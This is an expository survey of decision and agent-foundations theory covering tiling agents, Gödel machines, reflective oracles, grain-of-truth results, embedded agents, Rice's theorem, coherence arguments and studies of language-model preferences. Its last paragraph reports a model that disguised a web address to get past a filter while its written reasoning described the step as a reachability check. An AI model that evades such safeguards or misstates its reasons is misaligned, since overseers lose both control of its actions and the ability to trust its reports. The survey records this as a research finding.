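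### Tiling for updateless agents

Demski and colleagues give such a reason for agents that follow UDT. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance.

Their first theorem is about UDT 1.1, the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. For every policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without one. A robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron can instead pretend to use the iron, then act as the rewired robot would have. If outcomes depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation determines everything the agent will ever do, so no earlier agent has to trust a later one whose actions it cannot predict.

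Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, still evaluates actions by the agent's initial beliefs, but it chooses each action separately as it comes up, so the agent's choices can be badly coordinated. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2. It therefore presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10. An agent that can fail to coordinate its choices in this way has good reason to rewrite itself.

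The second theorem assumes that there are no such traps, which comes close to assuming that the agent makes good choices. In the third, the agent reasons about itself, knowing that its later choices will follow UDT 1.0 but not what they will be. The theorem shows that it will still not strictly prefer any self-modification. However, this result covers only modifications that change the agent's response to a single observation and do not lead to further modifications. The agent must also put a high enough value on its future choice before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

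A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces this foresight with learning. If the agent undervalues its future choice by at most 0.1, a self-modification can look at most 0.1 better than leaving itself alone, because later steps of the proof do not magnify the error. If the agent learns in a suitable way, the average error shrinks to zero. The basic version also assumes that the agent's choices in different situations are independent, but requiring the agent to explore is one way to drop this assumption.

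But an average can shrink to zero while the errors go on forever. An agent that made a mistake in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would meet the condition. This might be good enough for choosing routes, but a single bad rewrite of the agent itself could be permanent. Demski and colleagues make the related point that an agent cannot learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences.

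### Whether a Gödel machine would make its first rewrite

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on as before. It avoids the obstacle in simple cases. If the new code only presses a rewarding lever, it will not search for proofs, so the machine doesn't need to trust any future proofs. A commenter in *AI reflection problem* noticed that in such cases the machine jumps straight to a fixed strategy and never upgrades its proof searcher.

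A rewrite that keeps the searcher is harder to justify. Schmidhuber suggested that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worthwhile. But a faster searcher helps partly by finding later rewrites sooner, which is a benefit only if those rewrites are improvements. The machine will make them because it has proved that they are improvements, so to count this benefit in general, it must trust its own proofs. A machine with a limited lifetime needs to trust only proofs short enough to find in that time, but checking all of them directly would take far longer than it has.

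The commenter in *AI reflection problem* found no convincing argument that the search would ever succeed in complicated worlds, and thought Löb's theorem was only one of several possible obstacles. *The Self-Improvement Problem* adds that when programs may run for any length of time, a machine that accepts only proved improvements must miss infinitely many real ones. Schmidhuber answered that if no proof exists, people cannot do much either. That seems too strong, since programmers often improve software based on tests and experience.

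### Systems that change without proofs

In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a critic pointed out that a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions is a self-improving system, and that the Chinese economy is one too, in a sense. Neither proves that its changes are good. The critic thought there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, and that it would be better to wait until the real design was clearer than to work on one of them. More recently, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. On its account, Löb's theorem constrains self-improvement but does not prevent it.

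Yudkowsky agreed that the tiling paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". But he argued that anyone who could not describe a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power would be too confused about chess to build a practical one. Likewise, he thought that someone who could not explain why an idealised agent should trust its successor was not ready to build a real agent that stays stable. The proofs are a model of justified trust simple enough to analyse.

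He also started with proofs because he was concerned that small risks would accumulate over many self-modifications. If the axioms are true, valid proofs add no such risk, while a test of average performance might miss a rare but catastrophic fault.

Tests can also mislead without any rare faults. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes a case where each update genuinely passes a test but makes the system worse. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. The first update makes it solve one task quickly but lose the ability to solve another, which raises its score to 1 and lowers the number of tasks it can solve at any speed to 9. After five such updates, it scores 5 and can solve only those five tasks. Occasional retesting with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so this failure calls for better tests rather than proofs.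 A proof would help only if its axioms correctly described what the designers wanted, which the test did not.

Yudkowsky conceded that the comparison with chess might not hold. The rules of chess define perfect play, so the ideal machine is clearly solving the same problem as the practical one. Researchers have no agreed definition of justified trust for agents that reason under uncertainty, and a solution for agents that rely on proofs may not apply to them.

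## Agents that can model themselves: reflective oracles

An agent that shares its world with other agents has to predict programs that may be predicting it. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. The obvious way for each to predict the other is to run its code, but then the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever makes a choice.

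*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that a better method of prediction would not help. If the first player were going to play heads, the second would foresee this and play tails. The first would foresee that and play tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. A halting oracle would not help either, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, and players that consult it are not ordinary programs.

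AIXI has a similar difficulty. Its hypotheses are worlds that ordinary programs can generate, and no program can compute AIXI's choices in every case. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, so neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other. Adding such worlds to the hypotheses may not help, because the larger set can change which policy is best, and worlds that contain an agent with the new policy may be missing from it.

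### What the oracle answers

A reflective oracle is an imagined device that answers yes-or-no questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. The programs may also flip coins. Each question names a program *M* and a fraction *p* between 0 and 1, and asks whether the probability that *M* outputs 1 is greater than *p*. The oracle may answer at random, so let *O*(*M*, *p*) be the probability that it answers yes. It is reflective if, for every *M* and *p*,

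$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M, p) = 1$$

$$P(M = 0) > 1 - p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M, p) = 0$$

If *M* always stops and outputs 0 or 1, these conditions determine the answer unless *p* is exactly the probability that *M* outputs 1. In that case the oracle may answer yes, no, or at random with any odds. It randomizes afresh on each call, even when the question is the same.

The oracle has more freedom when a program sometimes runs forever. Suppose *M* outputs 1 half the time, outputs 0 30% of the time, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for any *p* below 0.5 and no for any *p* above 0.7, but the conditions allow either answer for values in between. A stricter definition makes the oracle behave as if *M* output 1 with a definite probability in this range, such as 0.6. It then answers yes for any *p* below 0.6 and no for any *p* above it.

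A program can find another program's probability to any desired precision, but not exactly, by querying the oracle about a series of thresholds and halving the range each time. The self-referring probabilities that Christiano, Yudkowsky and others constructed in 2013 had the same limitation, which prevents a paradox in both cases.

### The liar machine

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

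Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*, and there are three cases:

- If *q* is less than 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, so *q* would have to be 1.
- If *q* is greater than 1/2, the program outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, so *q* would have to be 0.
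- If *q* is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer as it likes, including yes half the time.

Only the last case is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin. The odds depend on the threshold. If the program asked about 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to say yes 70% of the time, so that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3.

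### Why such an oracle exists

One paradox has a consistent answer, but the oracle has to answer infinitely many questions at once, and many of them depend on one another. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's proof starts with an infinite table. It lists a probability that each program outputs 1 and a probability that the oracle answers yes to each question. The table describes a reflective oracle if its entries are consistent with one another. A program's entry must match the entries for what the program may become after one step of computation. If it flips a fair coin, for example, its entry must be the average of the entries for the two programs it may become. A question's entry must be 1 if the program's entry is above the threshold and 0 if it is below, and it can be any probability if the two are equal.

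These rules give corrected entries for any table, consistent or not. Because of ties, a table may have many possible corrections. The proof must show that some table is one of its own corrections. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees this if the possible corrections have no gaps and do not change abruptly as the table changes.

The liar machine shows why ties matter. The graph of the corrected value of *q* against the old one is flat at 1 up to *q* = 1/2 and flat at 0 afterwards. At 1/2, randomising is allowed, so the corrected value can be anything from 0 to 1. A vertical line therefore joins the two flat parts and crosses the diagonal, where the old and corrected values are equal. Without randomisation, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and never meet the diagonal.

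The theorem does not give a way to find the oracle. Later work showed that some reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's answers, but its output never shows how close they are.

### Choosing between $20 and $15

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory. In their simplest example, the agent gets $20 if it outputs 0 and $15 if it outputs 1. It could run a model of the world once for each action and compare the results, but the computation might never finish if the world contained other agents doing the same.

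The agent instead describes a test program *E* to the oracle. *E* runs the world with the agent's action set to 1, runs it again with the action set to 0, and compares the utilities, which lie between 0 and 1. It then outputs 1 with probability

$$P(E = 1) = \frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}$$

where *u*(1) and *u*(0) are the utilities of the two actions. If $20 has a utility of 1 and $15 a utility of 0.75, this is (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The agent asks whether *E* outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2. The oracle must answer no, so the agent outputs 0 and gets $20. Any advantage for action 1, however small, would push the probability above 1/2 and make the answer yes. If the actions were equally good, either answer would be fine.

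The agent makes one call to the oracle and stops, without ever running *E*, so other programs can safely include it in their own models of the world. If there are more than two actions, the agent can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

The oracle does not help identify the action among a robot's transistors, so someone still has to supply a version of the world in which the action can be set to 0 or 1.

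### Other agents as part of the world

With this method, a world can contain several agents without anyone listing them separately as players. Each agent's test program runs the whole world, including the other agents, and changes only that agent's action.

In Matching Pennies, suppose the second player plays heads more than half the time. The first player then does better with heads, so the oracle's answer makes it play heads every time. The second player then does better with tails, so it must never play heads, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that the second player plays heads less than half the time leads to a similar contradiction. So it plays heads exactly half the time, and by similar reasoning so does the first player. The oracle supplies the randomness, so neither program needs its own coin.

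This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player does as well as it can given the others' strategies. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it. Conversely, they showed how to turn certain finite sets of questions into a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers; the liar machine's question, for example, becomes a three-player game.

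Game theory usually treats players as special objects, but with reflective oracles they are ordinary parts of the world. This answers the objection that agents like AIXI cannot represent others of their own kind. It does not make the agents better at cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, so agents that use causal decision theory will defect whichever reflective oracle they use.

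### A grain of truth

These agents already have a model of their world, but real agents would have to learn one. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs give some probability to what the others will actually do. This condition is known as a grain of truth.

The grain of truth condition is hard to meet. Suppose two players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma consider only policies that cooperate until some round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best policy given these beliefs is also of this kind, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best policy is no longer among those they consider.

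Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used reflective oracles to construct a much larger list that contains its own best policies. The list consists of every world that a program with access to the oracle can generate. The argument has three steps:

1. A program with the oracle can calculate the average prediction of all these worlds, weighted by the agent's initial beliefs.
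2. A program with the oracle can also choose the best action given that average, by comparing actions as in the $20 example.
3. A world containing agents that choose this way is therefore one that a program with the oracle can generate, so it is on the list.

AIXI fails at the third step because computing its choices takes more computing power than its hypotheses have. Agents with a reflective oracle have the same computing power as their hypotheses.

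An agent that can represent the truth may still not learn to act well. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that play Matching Pennies forever without knowing the rules. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second one-third, though either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But if each has a dogmatic prior in favour of its own pattern, neither will ever try anything else, even though each considers the true situation possible.

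A method called Thompson sampling solves this problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes it explore enough to learn. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing close to its best response approaches 1. The agents may still be wrong about situations that never arise.

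Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, revisited Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the rules and do not use Thompson sampling. They say the 2016 paper did not state or prove the solution quite correctly, although Leike and Taylor worked on both papers. The new proof shows that such players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in repeated games. This includes equilibria in which players must randomise, which is surprising because nothing in Bayesian reasoning requires an agent to do so.

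In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own later actions instead of planning them all. Its guarantees assumed that its own policy was among those it considered possible, but nobody had constructed a list of policies for which this was true. The 2025 paper also used reflective oracles to construct one.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

Self-AIXI still has separate beliefs about itself and about its environment. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) studies an agent that combines them. The agent's hypotheses are programs with oracle access that generate the whole history, including its own actions. It chooses only its current action, picking the one that leads it to expect the highest total reward. It predicts its later actions the same way it predicts everything else.

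Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter had analysed, also predicts its own actions, but those actions may be too complex for any of its hypotheses to generate. With a reflective oracle, the agent's hypotheses include one that generates its behaviour, so standard results guarantee that its predictions of what actually happens become accurate.

The advantage is clearest for a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI, which always plans as if it will stay undamaged, would keep going back into those rooms. Wyeth's agent can learn that it tends to misbehave in them, and so avoid them.

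This creates a new problem, which Wyeth illustrates with an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose arriving has a utility of 10, staying put 7 and drowning 0. The agent will jump only if it is at least 70% confident that it will then choose to swim. If it starts out less confident, it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would jump because it assumes that it controls its later actions. But the same assumption makes it go back into the radioactive rooms, so it seems hard to design an agent that jumps but avoids the rooms.

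Wyeth tried to prove that such an agent behaves almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing this way. A later note on the post marks the theorem as "currently broken". The proof fails because the agent may undervalue actions it does not take. For example, an agent that stays on the island can predict its own behaviour almost perfectly and still be wrong about what it would do in the water.

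### Similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which a team mostly at Google released in November 2025, develops the theory of such agents much further. In the paper, a "universe" is a hypothesis that covers both the agent and its environment. An embedded Bayesian agent starts with probabilities for many universes and updates them after each of its own actions as well as after each percept. It picks actions by evidential decision theory, so its own choice can be evidence about what other agents will do.

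The framework measures how closely an agent's policy is related to its environment by

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\text{policy and environment})}{w(\text{policy}) \times w(\text{environment})}$$

where *w* is the agent's initial probability. For example, suppose an agent thinks that it is equally likely to be cautious or bold, and thinks the same of another agent. If it treats the two as unrelated, each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. If it expects them to be alike, it might give 40% to each matching combination and 10% to each of the others. *S* is then log₂(0.40/0.25), or about 0.68 bits, for a matching pair. An agent with these beliefs that finds itself acting boldly will raise its probability that the other is bold from 50% to 80%.

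If *S* is zero for every universe, the agent makes the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent that treats itself as separate from its environment. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under a universal prior, *S* is always nonzero for at least one universe, because a preference for short programs favours universes whose agents are alike. The theorem does not show that this similarity is strong enough to change the agent's choices.

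Another theorem shows that agents in a repeated game approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium" over time if each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth and leave every history possible. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. If the agents expect no similarity to one another, the result is close to a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, they may cooperate where they would defect in a Nash equilibrium.

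One example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, who may defect at first and cooperate later. An agent that cares only about the current round should cooperate once it is more than 50% sure that the players are identical, because cooperating gains it 1 if they are and loses it 1 if they are unrelated. Suppose the agent starts out 30% sure, and an unrelated player would have a 50% chance of defecting in the first round and a 40% chance of defecting in both of the first two.

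| Round | Chance that an unrelated player would have defected every time so far | Probability that the players are identical | Both players' move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 30% | Defect |
| 2 | 50% | 46% | Defect |
| 3 | 40% | 52% | Cooperate |

The agents become convinced that they are alike because they defect at the same time. An unrelated player could have produced the same evidence by making the same moves. If that player then defected in the third round, the agent would get nothing in that round but would learn that the two were different.

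For this to work, the true universe, with all its agents, must be on each agent's list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* achieves this either by extending reflective oracles to embedded agents or by replacing the oracle with a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor whose hypotheses include universes in which agents use that same predictor. The paper proves that such a predictor exists.

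### Which oracle

The existence proof shows that there is at least one reflective oracle, but there are many. Suppose two delivery robots have to carry a crate together. Each gets a utility of 10 if both go to the bridge, 7 if both go to the tunnel, and 0 if they go to different places. This game has three Nash equilibria: both robots go to the bridge, both go to the tunnel, or each goes to the bridge with a probability of 7/17. In the third, each robot's expected utility is only about 4.1.

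Each Nash equilibrium has its own reflective oracle, so the robots could do any of these things with the same code, beliefs and preferences. The designers therefore haven't fully specified the procedure until they say which oracle it uses. Choosing an oracle is like choosing a reference machine for AIXI, except that the robots must also share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting one consistent set of beliefs that all the players know. If the robots' makers had specified different oracles, one robot might go to the bridge and the other to the tunnel, and the theorems would not apply.

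One could specify an oracle by giving a method for constructing it, and Leike and colleagues found such a method. It goes through the questions in some order and, where several answers are consistent, picks one. Once the order and the rule for picking answers are fixed, the method defines a single oracle. But the order has nothing to do with crates, and the resulting oracle could send both robots to the tunnel.

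Wyeth suggests choosing a "cooperative" oracle, especially for games between copies, but has not yet studied the idea. For the two robots, the natural choice is the oracle that sends both to the bridge. The choice is less clear when the agents want different things. For example, if meeting at the bridge were worth 10 to the first robot and 7 to the second, and these values were reversed for the tunnel, no oracle would give both robots their best result.

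## Describing, explaining and predicting what an AI does

Two robots that meet at the bridge may be following a decision theory, or they may just happen to do what it recommends. The third premise of the case for transparent design is that the specification describes what the built agent actually does, so a coincidence is not enough. "Describes" can mean at least four things. Suppose the delivery robot takes the bridge, which has an expected utility of 8, rather than the tunnel, which has 7.

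- The theory may define the right action. The bridge is then the right choice even if the robot takes the tunnel.
- The theory may give the actual reason for the action. The robot took the bridge because its program calculated both numbers and picked the larger.
- The theory may predict the action. Someone who knew the theory and the robot's estimates could have worked out in advance that it would take the bridge.
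- The action may merely fit the theory. A robot that always turns left will take the bridge too, if the bridge is on the left.

Philosophers have made similar distinctions for human choices. Buchak (2009) reviewed *Decision Theory and Rationality*, in which José Luis Bermúdez argues that no single version of decision theory can guide choices, assess them, and explain and predict them. For example, when a disease threatens 600 people, many prefer a gamble to a plan described as "400 lives are lost", but prefer the same plan to the same gamble when the plan is described as "200 people are saved". A theory for assessing choices should treat the two descriptions as the same outcome, but a theory for predicting choices has to treat them as different outcomes. Buchak found this argument mostly convincing, but was not convinced by Bermúdez's further conclusion that no version can do even one of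 these jobs. Designers can avoid this particular conflict by building an agent that treats both descriptions alike.

### The reason for an action

If a designed agent's program carries out the calculation that a theory prescribes, the theory can both define the right action and give the actual reason the agent takes it. If a programmer accidentally swapped the scores for early and late delivery, the bridge would still be the right choice under the theory, but the robot would take the tunnel because of the swap. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, similarly separates the question of which decision theory is right from that of how to implement one in an AI.

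Engineers usually have to infer the reason for a trained system's output afterwards. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) describes the method LIME, which varies the input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. For a system that diagnoses patients, LIME might produce "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". But the system did not use that formula to reach its diagnosis. Peters quotes Cynthia Rudin's argument that if an explanation were completely faithful to a model, it would equal the model, and the original model would be unnecessary.

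People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. In one experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly handed them the other picture. Most participants didn't notice, and sincerely explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected. Peters thinks human explanations still have an advantage, because people who give a reason often go on to act in line with it, whereas current explanation systems don't make an AI act in line with the explanations they produce.

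Even when an AI's reason for an action is recorded, people may not be able to follow it, because the action's expected utility could be a sum of a billion terms. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, compares asking people for feedback on a far more capable AI's decisions to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog may still have a useful opinion on simpler questions, such as whether dinner should come before the park. With a specification, people could see how the AI compares options, but they might still be unable to check the comparison.

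### Predicting a better player

A weaker chess player can confidently predict losing to a stronger one, but cannot predict every move the stronger player will make. Anyone who could always predict those moves could make them too, and would play just as well. To predict the loss, the weaker player only needs to know what the opponent wants and how skilled the opponent is. Similarly, the makers of a delivery robot might expect it to get a parcel across an unfamiliar city on time without knowing which streets it will use.

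The argument does not rule out predicting individual moves. A chess program's makers can find its next move by running a second copy, but this takes about as much computing as the original, and they learn little about positions they haven't tried. They also can't run the copy on observations that nobody has made yet. Some moves are easy to foresee without a copy, such as the only legal way out of check.

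How accurately someone can forecast the result an agent will reach depends on how well they know its goal. A spectator who expects a grandmaster to win will be wrong if the grandmaster has taken a bribe to lose. Similarly, if an AI's makers made a mistake in its utility function, a more skilled AI will be better at reaching a result they did not expect. A specification therefore helps with prediction mainly because people can learn the agent's goal from it, provided its makers wrote the goal down correctly.

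### What Rice's theorem rules out

Designers would like to know what a program will do in every case, including untested ones. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can determine this for all programs. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

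For example, suppose a checker could always determine whether a control program would ever send the robot into the river. For any program *M*, we could write a control program that runs *M* in the background and then, if *M* stops, sends the robot into the river. Running the checker on this control program would show whether *M* ever stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every *M*, so the checker cannot exist.

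This rules out a checker that works on all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program, especially one written to make the proof easy. Suppose the last step in the robot's code replaces any "ford" command with "stop". The robot will then never issue a command to ford the river, whatever the rest of the code computes, and the proof needs to examine only the last step. Designers can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and run only the programs it verifies as safe. They will reject some safe programs, but that may be acceptable.

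Rice's theorem also does not apply to programs with fixed limits on their running time and input size, because one could in principle try every input. A single pass through a neural network has both limits, so the obstacle to checking it is the enormous number of possible inputs.

A proof may still leave out things the designers care about. The filter guarantees that the robot never issues a certain command, but the bridge could still flood. The guarantee also ends if the robot removes the filter while rewriting its own code. Proving that a program always takes the action with the highest expected utility is also much harder than proving that it never issues one command.

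### What a representation theorem proves

Whether actions fit a theory is a question one can ask of any system, designed or not. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which an agent's preferences among gambles fit expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
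- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which it prefers.

The preferences of any agent that maximises expected utility also meet all four conditions. When the conditions hold, an observer can work out the agent's utilities from its choices. Suppose the robot is indifferent between certain on-time delivery and a gamble with a 70% chance of early delivery and a 30% chance of late delivery. If early delivery has a utility of 10 and late delivery has a utility of 0, on-time delivery must have a utility of 7. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem starts from preferences among actions with uncertain results, and derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities.

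Neither theorem implies that the agent calculates anything. A robot that looks up every choice in a handwritten table could meet all the conditions. If the utilities only summarise the robot's choices, then "it took the bridge because the bridge had higher utility" explains little more than "it took the bridge because it is disposed to take the bridge". According to Buchak, Bermúdez makes this objection and adds that such a theory does not constrain choices in new situations.

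Critics also complain that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a function can assign 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it did, and 0 to every other history. Even a rock maximises a utility function of this kind. A subtler version redescribes the outcomes. A robot might prefer the bridge to the tunnel, the tunnel to the ferry and the ferry to the bridge, which seems to violate transitivity. But the preferences no longer form a cycle if "the bridge when the alternative was the tunnel" and "the bridge when the alternative was the ferry" count as different outcomes.

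The theorems therefore constrain choices only if something limits how finely people may divide outcomes. The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, but to apply this rule we must already know which preferences are rational. To test a machine, we only need to fix the list of outcomes before looking at its choices. Those choices could then form a cycle, so the absence of one is informative.

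### Whether capable agents must fit

Many AI researchers have expected highly capable agents to fit expected utility theory because agents that don't will waste resources. The robot with cyclic preferences, for example, could fall into what philosophers call a money pump. It might pay $1 to swap the ferry for the tunnel, $1 to swap the tunnel for the bridge, and $1 to swap the bridge for the ferry, which would leave it back where it started and $3 poorer.

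The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem supports the general expectation. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show what follows if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, but not that agents who violate those conditions will lose out. Money-pump arguments address this, but they need further assumptions, which Thornley finds especially doubtful when the condition is completeness.

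For example, suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, and still has none when the Rome holiday is made $1 worse. It might swap Rome for Oslo, then Oslo for the worse Rome holiday, and end up with something it likes less than what it had. But Thornley points out that it can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the better Rome holiday, it would keep Oslo. Its preferences would still be incomplete, but nobody could use a series of trades to leave it worse off than when it started.

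John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such an agent would have reason to complete its preferences. They treat it as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Suppose one deal would lower the first member's utility by 1 and raise the second's by 10, another would do the reverse, and each is equally likely to come up. If the members use their vetoes, neither deal goes through. If they agree in advance to accept whichever comes up, each expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. The agent then behaves as if it had a single utility function that is the sum of the two.

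This is a good reason to expect some agents to become more like utility maximisers, but only if such deals are available and the agent can bind itself to them. It still does not follow that every agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited. How well a real system fits the description of a utility maximiser therefore has to be tested.

Alex Altair, who works on the theory, says in *Agent foundations* that experiments on current AI models would not be useful for his research, because the models do not display the phenomenon he is trying to understand. A commenter replied that people are well approximated as agents in some ways and poorly in others. The commenter added that the most important question the theory could answer may be in which ways the systems we want to align are well or poorly approximated as agents.

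### What language models say they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 large language models on a fixed list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions with the order reversed, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

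Models do not always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a range of utilities, in the shape of a bell curve, instead of a single number. The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\Bigg(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\Bigg)$$

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures its spread, and Φ converts the result into a probability. For example, if *x* has an average of 7 and a spread of 0.6, and *y* has an average of 6 and a spread of 0.8, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

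For the largest models, fewer than 1% of all sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if the models had chosen at random. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and those models valued gambles at closer to the average utility of their outcomes. Because the list of outcomes was fixed in advance, these results are evidence that the models' answers fit a utility function.

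But the method mostly measures what models say they prefer. In a test closer to ordinary decisions, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time, and even in this test they only said what they would do. The researchers also found that a simple formula could recover the utilities from the models' internal activity, though this does not show that the activity causes the choices.

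Reversing the order of the options can also hide inconsistency, because a model that always answers "A" would choose each outcome half the time and so look indifferent between them.

Other tests have found less consistency. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, asked separate copies of a model for related probabilities and preferences on philosophical and other conceptual questions. A model should never, for instance, give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Even the best models fell well short of perfect consistency on 567 such requirements. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of people and of a rule that maximises expected payoff. Models trained to reason at length chose differently from conversational ones, so a finding about one kind may not apply to the other.

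### Newcomb-like questions

CDT and EDT both use expected utility, so finding that a model's answers fit expected utility does not show which decision theory they fit. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. The current version, DTBench, has 537 questions, according to the research group Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test understanding and have correct answers, such as what EDT recommends in a given case. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether to take one box.

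Cooper and colleagues report near-perfect understanding in Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026. The model answers 98% of the first group of questions correctly, while guessing would score 40%. The 2024 study found that models with better understanding agreed more with EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the same pattern in Anthropic's recent models. Agreement with EDT also rose when a model spent longer thinking.

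EDT may be the wrong label, because FDT gives the same answer to most of the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory recommends. In 90, it concluded that FDT and EDT give the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gives CDT's answer rather than EDT's, and it followed FDT in 10. Its answers therefore matched its own account of FDT in 100 of the 102 transcripts, though no expert had checked that account.

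Some of this may be recall. In one of the 12 cases, the honest researcher asks the stock-trading AI for $100 million. Mythos 5 refused to pay, but it also recognised the type of problem, recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusing, and noted the expected answer. A model's written reasoning may also differ from its actual reason. In a different test, Mythos 5 disguised a web address to get past a filter, but its written reasoning described the step as checking whether the network was reachable. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described the step as a trick to bypass the filter, though Anthropic warns that this tool can also be wrong.

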